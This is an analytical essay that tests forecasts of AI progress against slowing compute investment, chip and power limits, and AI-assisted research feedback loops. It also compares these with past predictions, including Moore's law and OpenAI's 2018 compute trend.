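OpenAI's plans are also hard to reconcile with a five-year delay. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*, describes a company presentation, obtained by the Financial Times, that projects about $856 billion of spending on compute and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030. OpenAI gave investors a target of roughly $600 billion in February, though the later figure may cover more kinds of spending. Edelman and Ho put OpenAI's yearly spending on compute at $13 billion in mid-2025. From that level, spending would need to grow steadily by about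 2.0× a year to total $856 billion. If it tripled in 2026, as Epoch AI's estimate of its recent growth suggests, 1.8× a year would be enough afterwards. Both rates are below the old 2.2×, so OpenAI is planning for a slowdown, but both are well above 1.5×.

### Whether the money is running out

Nesov's first condition was that spending would keep growing fast enough to pay for a $140 billion system in 2028. Enough money exists, since Amazon alone plans to spend about $220 billion in 2026, though across many sites and customers. The four companies together plan to spend $720–740 billion in 2026, nearly three times what they spent in 2024, which is average growth of 1.7× a year. Spending on the largest system can therefore grow 2.35× a year, as Nesov projects, only if developers put a rising share of all spending into that system.

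Companies have told investors to expect more investment in 2027, and Fitzgerald thinks the combined total will probably reach a trillion dollars. That would be about $270 billion more than in 2026 but growth of only 1.37×, so the logarithmic growth rate would fall by about 40% from its average since 2024. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) reports a Bank of America estimate as high as $1,163 billion, which would be growth of about 1.6× if it covers the same companies. SpaceX plans to raise its investment from $88 billion in 2026 to $278 billion in 2027, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*. If it does, and the other four companies reach a trillion, combined investment by all five will grow 1.56×.

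Paying for this growth has become harder. The four companies' free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and capital spending, fell 70% in a year, to $62 billion over the latest twelve months. Finance.ua reports that Amazon, Alphabet and Meta together spent $45 billion more than they took in during the third quarter, compared with a surplus of $36 billion a year earlier. Bank of America expects a combined shortfall of about $163 billion in 2027.

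Further growth in spending depends increasingly on lenders and shareholders, and some shareholders have objected. The Business Times' *Big Tech’s US$750 billion AI bet collides with slowing growth* (2026) reports that Alphabet lost nearly $500 billion of market value in one day after its October results. It also describes slowing growth in the advertising and retail businesses that fund much of the construction. Nesov put the financial limit at around 2029, but it could arrive a year or two sooner if outside investors become less willing to provide money.

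It is still unclear whether his second condition, commercial success on a new scale, will be met. In the comments, Nesov estimated that a product mildly useful to everyone in the world earns on the order of $100 billion a year, which would not support trillion-dollar budgets. OpenAI expects revenue of $105 billion in 2027, three times the 2026 figure, according to CNA's *OpenAI expects cash burn to surge to $45 billion in 2026* (2026). In the July presentation, revenue reaches $350 billion in 2030. These are the company's own projections, and they imply that revenue grows only 1.5× a year between 2027 and 2030.

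Even if OpenAI hits those targets, it will not buy a $770 billion training system in 2030. The system would cost more than twice OpenAI's expected revenue for that year and 90% of its compute budget for the whole five years. OpenAI's plan therefore supports Nesov's claim that the cost of the largest system can't keep growing 2.35× a year until 2030.

OpenAI may also struggle to pay for its present plan. CNA reports that the company will use up $45 billion of cash in 2026 and $40 billion in 2027. World Journal's *AI開發商後悔租借太多算力 開始轉售彌補損失* reports that OpenAI has cut the target for its latest funding round from $30 billion to $20 billion and is still having trouble raising the money.

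### Factories, packaging and memory

Commenters on Nesov's essay expected chip factories to become a limit around 2028, but shortages came earlier. Chen (2026), in *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*, reports that in September 2026 TSMC was short of capacity for its two most advanced manufacturing processes and for CoWoS, the packaging step that follows. CoWoS joins processors and stacks of fast memory into a single unit.

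TSMC is expanding its packaging capacity quickly in response. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase* gives industry estimates of 106,000 wafers a month in 2026 and a target of 227,000 in 2027, which is growth of 2.1×. (A wafer is the disc of silicon on which manufacturers make chips.) Newly sold AI computing capacity has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. To sustain that rate, TSMC's customers would have to get about 17% more computing power out of each packaged wafer. The commenter's estimate that hardware efficiency grows 1.35× a year suggests that they can.

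Supply would still be tight for much of 2027. The research firm DIGITIMES expects demand to average 180,000 wafers a month, according to UDN's *2027年先進封裝晶片由台積電主導 CoWoS 外溢帶動 OSAT 需求增5.5倍*. If capacity rises evenly from 106,000 to 227,000 over the year, it will average about 167,000.

Lead times have lengthened, as Edelman and Ho predicted, though only by months so far. Tom's Hardware reports that packaging equipment used to arrive in three to six months and now takes up to eight, while factories take much longer. JPMorgan expects TSMC to add two to three times its usual yearly capacity in both 2027 and 2028, partly from four new plants for one of its advanced processes, according to UDN's *小摩：台積電產能加速擴張到2028年*. If that forecast is right, growth in chip production won't slow to the commenter's long-run rate of 1.3× a year before 2029.

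The best evidence on memory is how far ahead Nvidia now buys. Its commitments to suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in six months, and the company attributed the latest increase mainly to multiyear memory contracts, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). A buyer signs contracts like these when it fears a shortage. But the contracts also give memory makers a reason to add capacity, so they are stronger evidence that memory is a limit than of how long it will remain one.

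Shortages have kept margins high, so the one-off gain in computing power from lower margins hasn't begun. The commenter had expected margins to fall in a flat market. Nvidia's gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, was 74.8% in the quarter to October 2026, and the company expects 71% to 72% in the next quarter, according to Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026). Even that small fall might reflect more expensive components rather than cheaper chips, and only cheaper chips would give buyers more computing power. TSMC is reportedly considering raising prices by up to 20% for packaging and 5% to 10% for advanced wafers.

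### Power and sites

Nesov's $140 billion of computing hardware would need about 5 gigawatts of power and another $60 billion of buildings and equipment. He was unsure that anyone would build a site that large by 2028, because in 2025 he had heard too little talk of such projects. He thought 2 gigawatts more likely, with 5-gigawatt sites following between 2029 and 2031. On his figures, a 2-gigawatt limit would hold the 2028 system to about 40% of what the trend predicts. OpenAI's internal forecast of roughly 12 gigawatts by the end of 2027 doesn't show whether any single site will reach 5 gigawatts, because it covers all the company's sites together.

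Edelman and Ho allowed two to three years to build a large power plant, the low end of a historical range of two to six. They expected demand for AI to overcome some of the usual obstacles. Local politics may add new obstacles. World Journal describes growing opposition to data centres in the United States, where more Democratic lawmakers are proposing to restrict where companies can build them or to pause construction.

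Fitzgerald reports that Microsoft cut its planned spending for 2026 from $175 billion to $170 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. It is unclear from this explanation whether power, buildings or chips caused the delay. A 3% cut that moves spending into the next year has little effect on growth, but the lead-time argument predicts delays of this kind.

### Surplus chips at the end of 2026

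In November 2026, after years of shortage, the market had a surplus of chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* reports that the surplus appeared within weeks. According to NOWnews, one executive told The Information that prices for multiyear rentals of some of Nvidia's most advanced chips had fallen 30% to 40%. If demand were weakening, the limit on spending that Nesov expected around 2029 might already be close.

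A US rule that took effect on 19 November could also explain at least part of the surplus. It requires data centres in several countries to obtain a licence for advanced American chips if they provide substantial computing capacity to Chinese customers. Mint's *US closed cloud loophole for China* reports that sellers then offered thousands of chips meant for such data centres. One index of hourly rental prices for Nvidia's B300 fell about 7%. A rule like this sends existing chips to other buyers and lowers prices once, so the drop doesn't show that those buyers want less computing power than before.

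Other evidence points to weaker demand. World Journal relays reports that some AI companies regret renting so much capacity and are reselling it, and that two measures of overall spending on AI services have stalled. But the main rental indices have stayed fairly steady, and most of their data come from smaller cloud companies rather than the largest buyers. Nvidia more than doubled its data-centre revenue in the year to October, although those sales came before the surplus appeared.

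If investors lost confidence now, the amount of computing power would not be affected for some time. Companies have already ordered chips and begun data centres for delivery in 2027 and 2028, and long lead times delay a slowdown as well as an expansion. New orders, rental prices and borrowing would give forecasters earlier warning because they would change well before the total stock of computing power does.

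## Converting slower computing growth into slower AI progress

Forecasters still have to convert a projection of computing power into a projection of AI progress. In the simplest conversion, the two growth rates are proportional, so if compute grows half as fast on a logarithmic scale, the time horizon does too. Whitfill and colleagues derive this rule from two equations. Most of the dispute is about the second, which treats algorithmic progress as depending only on computing power.

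### From compute to time horizon

In the first equation, the time horizon H depends only on effective compute, which is training compute C multiplied by the gain A from better algorithms:

H = F(A × C).

Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

growth of H = γ × (growth of C + growth of A),

where γ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when effective compute rises by 1%.

The second equation is a standard one from the economics of innovation:

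dA/dt ∝ A^(1−β) × E^λ.

E is the compute that researchers use for experiments. A larger λ means that extra experiments help more, and a larger β means that new ideas get harder to find more quickly. Dividing both sides by A shows that the growth rate of A is proportional to E^λ ÷ A^β. If algorithms improve too fast, the denominator outgrows the numerator and progress slows down. If they improve too slowly, progress speeds up. The growth rate settles where the two grow equally fast, so

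growth of A = (λ ÷ β) × growth of E.

If training and experiments each take a fixed share of a developer's research compute, C and E grow at the same rate. Combining the equations then gives

growth of H = γ × (1 + λ ÷ β) × growth of research compute.

If γ is constant, halving the growth rate of compute halves the growth rate of the horizon. The rule depends on five assumptions:

- Training compute and algorithms affect the horizon only through their product.
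- Experimental compute limits algorithmic progress, and research labour does not.
- Training and experiments keep their shares of research compute.
- Algorithmic progress has had time to settle at its new rate.
- Each 1% of extra effective compute keeps lengthening the horizon by the same percentage.

Whitfill and colleagues infer the last assumption from history. Both the horizon and OpenAI's research compute grew at nearly constant rates up to 2025, which would be a coincidence if γ had been changing. They acknowledge that the second assumption rules out a software feedback loop.

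### The test on Llama and Qwen

If γ is constant, models that share the same algorithms should fall on a straight line when the logarithm of their horizon is plotted against the logarithm of their training compute, and the slope should be the same for every model family. Whitfill and colleagues checked this on Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, which both come in several sizes. They estimated most of the horizons from benchmark scores. They also ran the Llama models on METR's own tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does. This gave 30 points covering roughly a 10,000-fold range of compute.

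Whitfill and colleagues let each combination of model family and benchmark have its own starting level. A single shared slope then fit the remaining variation with an R² of 0.906, although the points levelled off at the highest compute. One possible reason is that Meta trained every size of Llama on the same text, which left the largest model short of data. The researchers therefore replaced each model's compute with the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss, and the R² rose to 0.949. The slope was about 0.45, so ten times as much compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times as long.

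Two families are a small sample, and both date from 2024, before most developers trained models to reason. The test covers only the first equation. It provides no evidence that experimental compute drives algorithmic progress, so a model in which researchers matter more would pass it equally well. Whitfill and colleagues use this slope to estimate algorithmic progress at 3.5× a year, with a 95% interval from about 1.9× to 37×.

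### Why harder milestones slip further

Whitfill and colleagues based a forecast on OpenAI's spending plans up to 2030, as of September 2025. In this forecast, compute grows at close to its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. Models would reach a one-month time horizon at 50% reliability in 2033, rather than in 2029 as on the old trend. At 80% reliability, they would reach it seven years later than on the old trend.

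Suppose growth drops to a fraction ρ of its old rate, and the old trend would have reached a milestone D years after the drop. Then

delay = D × (1 ÷ ρ − 1).

If the growth rate halves, a milestone that was one year away arrives a year late, and one that was five years away arrives five years late. A model's 80% horizon is shorter than its 50% horizon, so when growth slows, a one-month horizon at 80% is further away than one at 50%. More of the growth needed to reach it happens at the slower rate, so it is delayed by more.

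The forecast depends on a severe slowdown. If the break comes at the start of 2028, the dates 2029 and 2033 imply that growth falls to 40% of its old rate or less. OpenAI has since raised its spending plans. The $856 billion in its July 2026 presentation implies that spending grows 1.8× to 2.0× a year. If price-performance improves 1.4× a year, computing power grows 2.5× to 2.8× a year. OpenAI's research compute had been growing roughly 3.4× a year, about as fast as the time horizon. If research keeps its share of total compute, its growth rate falls by only a sixth to a quarter, and a milestone three years away arrives six months to a year late. Both estimates use the same conversion rule, so they differ only because of their compute forecasts.

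The levelling-off among the larger models could also mean that returns are concave, with each doubling of the horizon needing more compute than the last. Whitfill and colleagues fitted a curve that allows for this and got an R² of 0.972, though a more flexible curve would be expected to fit better. With this curve, the delay in reaching a one-week horizon grew from two years to seven, because more of the required compute has to be obtained after the slowdown, when each doubling of compute takes longer. Their main forecast is therefore a lower bound on the delay if returns are concave, and an upper bound if they are increasing.

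### Adding researchers

Whitfill and colleagues also tried a version in which researchers and experiments both contribute to algorithmic progress. If α is the weight on researchers, then

growth of H = γ × [(1 + (λ ÷ β)(1 − α)) × growth of compute + (λ ÷ β)α × growth of staff].

They set α to 0.67 and λ ÷ β to 0.95, which are estimates for OpenAI, whose staff had grown 1.6× a year. They say that with these values, halving the growth rate of compute lowers the growth rate of the horizon by about 45%, rather than 50%.

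The weights are 1.31 for compute and 0.64 for staff. The logarithmic growth rate of staff is 0.47, and that of compute is 1.39 if compute grows 4× a year, so the weighted sum is 1.82 + 0.30 = 2.12. Halving compute's logarithmic growth rate removes 0.91, or 43% of that sum. A 45% reduction would require compute to grow nearly 8× a year before the slowdown, so the 45% figure is either slightly high or rounded.

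The rate of staff growth matters more than this discrepancy. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that the number of staff at leading developers has grown 2× to 3× a year. At those rates, the fall is between 36% and 40%. But a shortage of money would probably slow hiring as well as chip purchases, and if the growth rates of staff and computing power both halve, the fall is again the full 50%.

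### Faster growth since 2024

The derivation assumes that the horizon grows at a constant rate, which has since become doubtful. On METR's enlarged task set, the horizon doubled every 89 days from 2024, compared with every 196 days since 2019, so its growth rate was about 2.2 times as high. On the original tasks, it was about 1.8 times as high. If the proportional rule had held, growth in research compute would have had to rise from about 4× a year to between 12× and 21× a year.

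Public data show no growth in computing power close to the 12× or more a year needed to explain the rise in the measured rate of AI progress. Even training compute has grown only about 5× a year. Cunningham and colleagues warn that data on training compute have been scarce since 2024, but growth that fast would have required more chips than were sold. METR's investigation at Anthropic also ruled out faster compute growth as the cause of the company's more recent acceleration. Something other than compute growth must have raised the measured rate.

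The effect of a compute slowdown now would depend on what that was. In the table, the starting doubling time is 89 days and the growth rate of compute is halved.

| Explanation of the faster growth | Doublings a year afterwards | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Each unit of compute growth now produces more horizon growth | 2.05 | 178 days |
| A separate source adds to the old rate and will last | 3.17 | 115 days |
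| A separate source added to the old rate and has run out | 0.93 | 392 days |

In the first case, the horizon grows slightly faster than its average rate since 2019 even after the slowdown. In the third, growth falls by more than three-quarters, mostly for reasons unrelated to compute. Part of the acceleration may also come from the time-horizon scale itself, which is consistent with Nguyen and Fithian's results.

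### Gains that are costly to repeat

The philosopher Toby Ord has made the most detailed case for the third row. Reasoning models depend on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many problems and is trained to repeat whatever led to correct answers. They also run for longer on each problem. In charts that OpenAI published for its first reasoning models, 100 times more running time raised scores on a mathematics competition from about 20% to 80%. A similar gain from reinforcement learning required increasing the compute used for that training by a factor of about 10,000.

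Ord combined this with estimates that 1,000 times more running time improves a model about as much as 100 times more compute in ordinary training on text. Each GPT generation used roughly 100 times more of that training compute than the one before. By this reasoning, reinforcement learning would need a million times more compute to match the improvement from one GPT generation to the next.

The first increases in reinforcement learning took little extra compute because developers started from almost nothing. If reinforcement learning takes 1% as much compute as the rest of training, multiplying it by ten raises the total by only 9%. Once it takes as much as the rest, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. Ord thought that xAI's Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025 and that other developers were close. If he is right, growth since 2024 includes a gain that took little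 extra compute and that developers can't repeat.

Epoch AI replied that there is little data on reinforcement learning and that developers have probably made it much more efficient since those early models. Ord's million-fold figure also combines several rough ratios from different tests and models, so an error in any of them could change it greatly. His argument starts from a more reliable premise, that a cost that begins close to zero can grow quickly for a while with little effect on the total.

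Ord also points out, in *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, that forecasts of the time horizon leave out the cost of running a model to do the work. If models reach longer horizons only by spending more relative to a human's wage, they could pass a milestone before anyone can afford to use them. Epoch AI responds that the cost of any given capability falls quickly, so this problem may not last.

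Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found that the ratio of AI cost to human cost for tasks at each leading model's 50% horizon had not risen from one model to the next. When it capped AI spending at 1/32 of the human cost, the horizon still doubled about every three months. Longer running time therefore doesn't explain the recent trend, at least on METR's tasks. This has little bearing on Ord's argument about the cost of training. He also expected appreciable slowing only from 2027, so fast growth in 2026 is consistent with his view.

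### The software feedback loop

The second row of the table fits a different explanation, which is that AI systems have begun to do AI research. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, a report from the research organisation Forethought, consider what happens once AI can do all of this research. Developers could then run far more automated researchers than there are leading human ones. Better algorithms would let the same chips run more and better automated researchers, and those researchers would find better algorithms, so progress could speed up even without more chips.

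Progress accelerates if this feedback outweighs the growing difficulty of finding ideas. Suppose that doubling algorithmic efficiency, A, doubles the research labour that a fixed stock of chips can supply, while the compute for experiments stays constant. In the version of Whitfill and colleagues' model that includes labour, the growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(αλ − β), so progress accelerates if αλ ÷ β is greater than 1. With their values, this ratio is 0.67 × 0.95 = 0.64, so progress would gradually slow.

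Eth and Davidson reach the opposite conclusion. They compare growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of human researchers, and find that efficiency has probably grown faster. But the compute available for experiments also grew rapidly over the same years. If those experiments contributed to the efficiency gains, counting only people understates the growth in research effort and makes the feedback look stronger than it is.

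Eth and Davidson accept that fixed compute would limit experiments and that training each new generation of models takes time. They argue that better algorithms would ease both limits by reducing the compute needed for experiments and training runs. This depends on researchers learning what they need from small experiments. If they can test a new method only at the scale of the largest models, making small runs more efficient helps much less.

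Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure the loop as it stands now. (Whitfill is a co-author, so the same researcher has worked on the case for deceleration and the case for acceleration.) They define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that needs no growth in compute, staff or other outside inputs. It occurs if

return to research × gain in research effort per unit of capability × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1.

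They set the first factor at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs had both roughly tripled each year. The third factor is the number of points gained on the Epoch Capabilities Index when the logarithm of algorithmic efficiency rises by one, which is about 6.5. The second factor must therefore exceed 1 ÷ 6.5, or about 15% more research effort for each point of the index.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual figure is 9%. Anthropic staff reported a fourfold productivity gain in a survey published with Claude Mythos Preview. Cunningham and colleagues spread this gain over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.8, which gives 9% per point because the sixteenth root of 4 is about 1.09. They think fourfold is very likely too high, and even that is less than the gain of about ninefold needed to reach the threshold over the same 16 points.

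The threshold is much less certain than the arithmetic suggests. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithmic efficiency improves 10× a year. If research inputs still only tripled each year, the return to research would be 2.1 and the threshold would drop to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. But if AI had already contributed to that faster progress, research effort would also have grown faster and the threshold would be higher. METR (2026), a note by two of the co-authors, calls the calibration very loose and concludes that an extended, rapid acceleration can't be ruled out.

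A feedback loop doesn't have to cross the threshold to change a forecast. Let ℓ be the product of the three factors. With a return to research of 1 and ℓ below 1, algorithmic progress settles at

growth of A = (growth of outside research inputs + ℓ × growth of training compute) ÷ (1 − ℓ).

If outside inputs and training compute both grow half as fast, A also grows half as fast. A weak loop therefore amplifies growth but leaves the proportional rule intact. The rule breaks down as ℓ approaches 1, because progress then depends less and less on outside inputs. While ℓ is rising, progress can speed up even as compute growth slows. This would look like a failure of the rule, even though compute still mattered.

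The 9% estimate puts ℓ at about 0.56. At that value, if outside inputs triple each year and training compute quadruples, algorithms would eventually improve more than 70× a year, far above any current estimate. Either the loop is weaker than the survey suggests, or most of its effect is still to come. The loop also doesn't explain well why the faster trend began in 2024, since studies of early coding agents in 2025 had not clearly found any productivity gain.

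The loop seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite two figures from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The lines of code merged per engineer per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026. In a comparison of research decisions, Mythos Preview did better than human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the company's 2025 models. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute spent running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily AI use rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August.

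These figures mostly measure how much AI researchers use, which can grow much faster than what they discover. Cunningham and colleagues describe an experiment that compares the two more directly. METR had AI agents try to speed up the training of a small language model and measured the improvement per dollar spent. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but their progress largely stopped after a few thousand dollars per run, while human contributors kept finding more. If research generally works this way, there will soon be few easy ideas left for extra AI labour to find.

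Cunningham and colleagues also expect AI to help more with some parts of research than others. Suppose training requires two processes and AI improves only one. Progress speeds up until the other process accounts for most of the cost, then stalls. They call this a growth spurt. A spurt could hide a compute slowdown for a year or two, but once it ended, something like the proportional rule would apply again.

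### Algorithms that depend on scale

Algorithmic progress may depend on compute even more directly than Whitfill and colleagues assume. An earlier study estimated that training efficiency improved 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce that gain by removing individual innovations from small models and measuring how much more compute they then needed. Together, the innovations they tested accounted for less than a tenfold gain.

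Most of the missing gain appeared in experiments that varied the scale of training. These compared the transformer, the design behind modern language models, with the older LSTM (long short-term memory network). The transformer was 7.9 times as efficient at a modest level of performance and 29 times as efficient at a better one. Extrapolating to the scale of 2023 training runs gives it a 352-fold advantage. A change in how developers divide compute between model size and data adds another 3.7-fold at that scale, and innovations that help equally at every scale add 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, and the two that depend on scale account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

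On this account, much of the apparently steady progress in algorithms comes from one 2017 invention, the transformer, whose advantage increases as models grow. If compute stopped growing, that part of the progress would stop at once, however many researchers were working on algorithms.

This mechanism gives almost the same conversion rule. Gundlach and colleagues' figures imply that efficiency improved about 2.1× a year while compute for notable models grew 4.1×. If compute growth halves, the 88% of efficiency growth that depends on scale also halves, while the other 12% is unaffected. Growth in effective compute then falls by 48%, even if the pace of invention is unchanged.

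The 88% figure relies on a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had fewer than 30 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and Gundlach and colleagues projected the results to training runs about a million times larger. Scale-dependent changes still made up most of the gain when they varied the difference in scaling by 25% in either direction. Their reconstruction still falls short of the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5, and it stops in 2023, before reasoning models appeared.

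Cunningham and colleagues object that developers may have found algorithms that work best at large scale because they expected to train at that scale. If compute were fixed, developers would have more reason to look for methods that work best in small training runs, as university laboratories already do. Estimates based on past progress would then overstate how much progress depends on growing compute, although redirecting the research would take time.

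### Simulations of stopped and reduced compute

The AI Futures Model, a simulation of how AI research becomes automated, combines several of these effects. With one set of assumptions, AI can automate coding in 2030 and becomes superintelligent (far more capable than humans) 1.33 years later. The table shows what happens if compute for training and experiments stops growing.

| Growth in compute stops | Coding automated | Time from there to superintelligence |
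|---|---|---|
| Never | 2030 | 1.33 years |
| Start of 2027 | 2039 | Well over 5 years |
| Start of 2029 | March 2031 | About 4 years |

Stopping growth in computing power in 2027 makes the time to automated coding about four times as long. Stopping it in 2029 makes the remaining time less than twice as long, because developers keep the chips they already have and are by then much closer to automated coding.

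A rough calculation reproduces the fourfold figure. In the simulation, ten times more experimental compute raises research effort about 2.5-fold, an estimate based on interviews and surveys. Growing compute then accounts for about 70% of the growth in research effort, and growing staff for the rest. Without compute growth, software progress gradually falls towards 30% of its normal rate, averaging about half the normal rate over the first 12 years. If software normally accounts for half of all progress and compute for the other half, overall progress in those years averages about a quarter of its normal rate.

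Whitfill and colleagues' model with researchers gives a long-run result similar to the simulation's. If compute stops growing, staff growth alone supports 14% of the old rate of progress (0.30 ÷ 2.12), compared with 15% in the simulation (half of 30%). The simulation's 12-year average is higher because progress adjusts slowly.

A 2026 calculation based on the same simulation asked what would happen if a developer lost nine-tenths of its research compute. Progress between the same two milestones took about six times as long as it would with compute frozen at its original level, with an 80% interval of 3.5 to 8. The slowdown is less than tenfold because the developer keeps its existing models and because research effort falls by less than compute does. If research effort falls by a factor f, the eventual slowdown is

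N = (f × 10^b)^(1 ÷ (1 + b)),

where b describes how quickly software improvements get harder to find. With f at 2.5, N is 5 if b is 1, and 6.3 if b is 2.

The sixfold figure applies to a sudden cut, so it shouldn't be used in a forecast of gradually slowing investment. It is also uncertain, mainly because the current rate of software progress is hard to estimate. Both simulations take another important number, the value of extra experiments, from researchers' opinions. The simulations are useful for identifying which assumptions matter, but they provide little independent evidence about the size of the effect.

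### The delay before a slowdown becomes visible

All these conversions give the long-run growth rate. In Whitfill and colleagues' model, the gap between the current rate of algorithmic progress and its new long-run rate halves in roughly the doubling time of experimental compute divided by λ. If λ is 1, that takes about six months when compute grows 4× a year and about a year when it grows 2×. The table applies this to a sudden drop in compute growth from 4× to 2× a year, using the values of γ and λ ÷ β given earlier, without treating researchers as a separate input.

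| Years since compute growth halved | Algorithmic progress, yearly factor | Time horizon compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.7× | On trend |
| 1 | 2.4× | 1.6 times shorter |
| 2 | 2.1× | 2.7 times shorter |
| 3 | 2.0× | 4.8 times shorter |

METR's error bars are about a factor of two in each direction, and the shortfall takes a year and a half to get that large. The model also leaves out the delay before new chips improve released AI systems. Developers have to install the chips, run experiments, and train and test a system, which could easily add six months to a year. It is therefore plausible that progress would visibly slow only two or three years after compute growth does, even if the proportional rule is exactly right.

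Developers can lengthen the lag before AI progress slows by moving chips from customers to research, and a growth spurt from AI-assisted research could lengthen it further. If most algorithmic gains depend directly on scale, the lag is shorter, because those gains slow as soon as growth in training runs does. Growth in chip sales fell after 2023, but this doesn't test any of these effects, since growth in the total stock of compute has slowed only slightly. If compute growth did halve, one year of steady progress would be weak evidence about whether compute matters. By the third year, the shortfall would be nearly fivefold, too large to fall within METR's error bars.

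## How past forecasts of slowing and continuing growth turned out

For decades, some forecasters have predicted that growth in computing would slow and others that it would continue. Enough time has passed to check some of these predictions, and it is useful to compare them with a forecast that simply extends the old growth rate. Someone who correctly predicts a slowdown can still be less accurate than this simple extension if the predicted slowdown comes too early or is too severe. But the extension can also be far off if its growth rate comes from a few unusual years.

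### Transistors and clock speed

In 1965 Gordon Moore expected the number of transistors on a given area of chip to double every year. Nagy and colleagues note that in 1975 he revised his forecast to a doubling every two years. The slower rate has described transistor counts well enough that people now call it Moore's law. *Transformative AI and Compute*, a series of forum essays about hardware and AI forecasts, uses the term this way.

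If density doubled exactly every two years from 1975, it rose 32-fold by 1985. A forecaster who kept the old rate of one doubling a year would have predicted a 1,024-fold rise, which is 32 times too high. By 1995 the forecast would have been about a thousand times too high. Moore's revised forecast was much better than a straight-line extrapolation, although it halved the growth rate all at once.

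Clock speed is a more extreme example. The clock speed of personal-computer processors grew 1.37× a year from 1981 to 2000, before heat stopped the rise. Anyone who ignored the slowdown and extended that rate from 2000 would have expected about 47 billion cycles a second by 2010, 13 times the actual figure.

### The fast trend of 2012 to 2018

In 2018 OpenAI estimated that the compute used in the largest AI training runs had been doubling about every three and a half months since 2012, or growing roughly 11× a year. The estimate covered systems from AlexNet, the image-recognition model that started the deep-learning boom, to AlphaGo Zero, a Go-playing system that used 300,000 times as much compute.

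OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* argued that the trend could continue for several more years. Companies were using most of their AI chips to run models, so they could move many of them to training. The world also spent about a trillion dollars a year on hardware, so absolute limits were far away. OpenAI concluded only that it would be a mistake to be confident that the trend would stop in the short term. Greg Brockman, one of its founders, went further and told a US congressional hearing that he expected the trend to last another five years using only proven hardware, as reported in *Interpreting AI compute trends* (Carey, 2018).

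The "AI and Compute" trend of rapid growth in training compute stopped almost immediately after 2018. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, a forum post, the compute used in the largest training run doubled about ten times between 2015 and 2018 but less than once between 2018 and 2021.

Five more years at the old rate would have multiplied AlphaGo Zero's compute by about 145,000, to 2 × 10^28 FLOP. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023, used about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, so the forecast was about a thousand times too high.

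However, most of this error came from the growth rate OpenAI had measured, not from extending a trend. Epoch AI later estimated that training compute grew 4× to 5× a year from 2010 to 2024. Extending the trend from AlphaGo Zero at 4× a year gives a forecast for 2023 that is about eight times too high, instead of a thousand times. The remaining error suggests that AlphaGo Zero used unusually large amounts of compute for its date. Ending the series at such a model made past growth look faster and started the forecast too high.

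### Carey's estimate of when the money would run out

Carey estimated how long the trend could last before nobody could afford it. The compute used in the largest experiments was growing tenfold about every year, while the price of a given amount of compute fell tenfold every 4 to 12 years. The cost of the largest experiment was therefore rising tenfold every 1.1 to 1.4 years. AlphaGo Zero had cost roughly $10 million, and the largest technology companies had research budgets of about $20 billion a year.

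At that pace, a single experiment would cost as much as a whole research budget after 3.5 to 4.5 years. If the US government spent 1% of the country's output, the same share as at the peak of the atomic bomb project, it would have about $200 billion, and the trend could last 5 to 6 years. Carey also allowed for specialised chips that made computing 1,000 times cheaper, which would add another 3 to 4 years. He concluded that the trend could last at most 3.5 to 10 years.

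(There is a slip in the calculation. Carey used the number of years per tenfold increase where the formula needs the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting it shortens each estimate by about 7% or 8%, so the conclusion barely changes.)

The trend ended within Carey's time limit, so his forecast was more accurate than Brockman's, but lack of money didn't end it. According to the forum post, GPT-3 cost between $5 million and $12 million in 2020, far below Carey's limit of $20 billion for a company. Carey had presented his dates as upper limits and warned that growth might stop sooner if AI research proved less useful than expected. His calculation could rule out another decade of growth at that rate without showing that growth was about to slow.

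It also gave little guidance about what would happen next. Carey suggested that the size of experiments might keep growing slowly with Moore's law. If training compute had doubled every two years, it would have grown 5.7-fold from 2020 to 2025. Epoch AI measured growth of 5× a year for leading language models, which amounts to about 3,000-fold over the same period.

### CSET's forecast of a turn towards efficiency

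Andrew Lohn and Micah Musser extended the same trend in *AI and Compute* (2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET). They calculated when training one leading model would cost more than the yearly economic output of the United States.

| Assumption about the compute a dollar buys | Cost passes US output |
|---|---|
| No improvement | June 2026 |
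| Doubles every four years | November 2026 |
| Doubles every two years | May 2027 |

The supply of chips would run out even sooner. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI chips reached data centres each year. By December 2025, training a single model on the old trend would require all the chips in service for three years. If the estimated number of chips were too low by a factor of ten, this would happen only about 11 months later, because demand on that trend doubles every 3.4 months.

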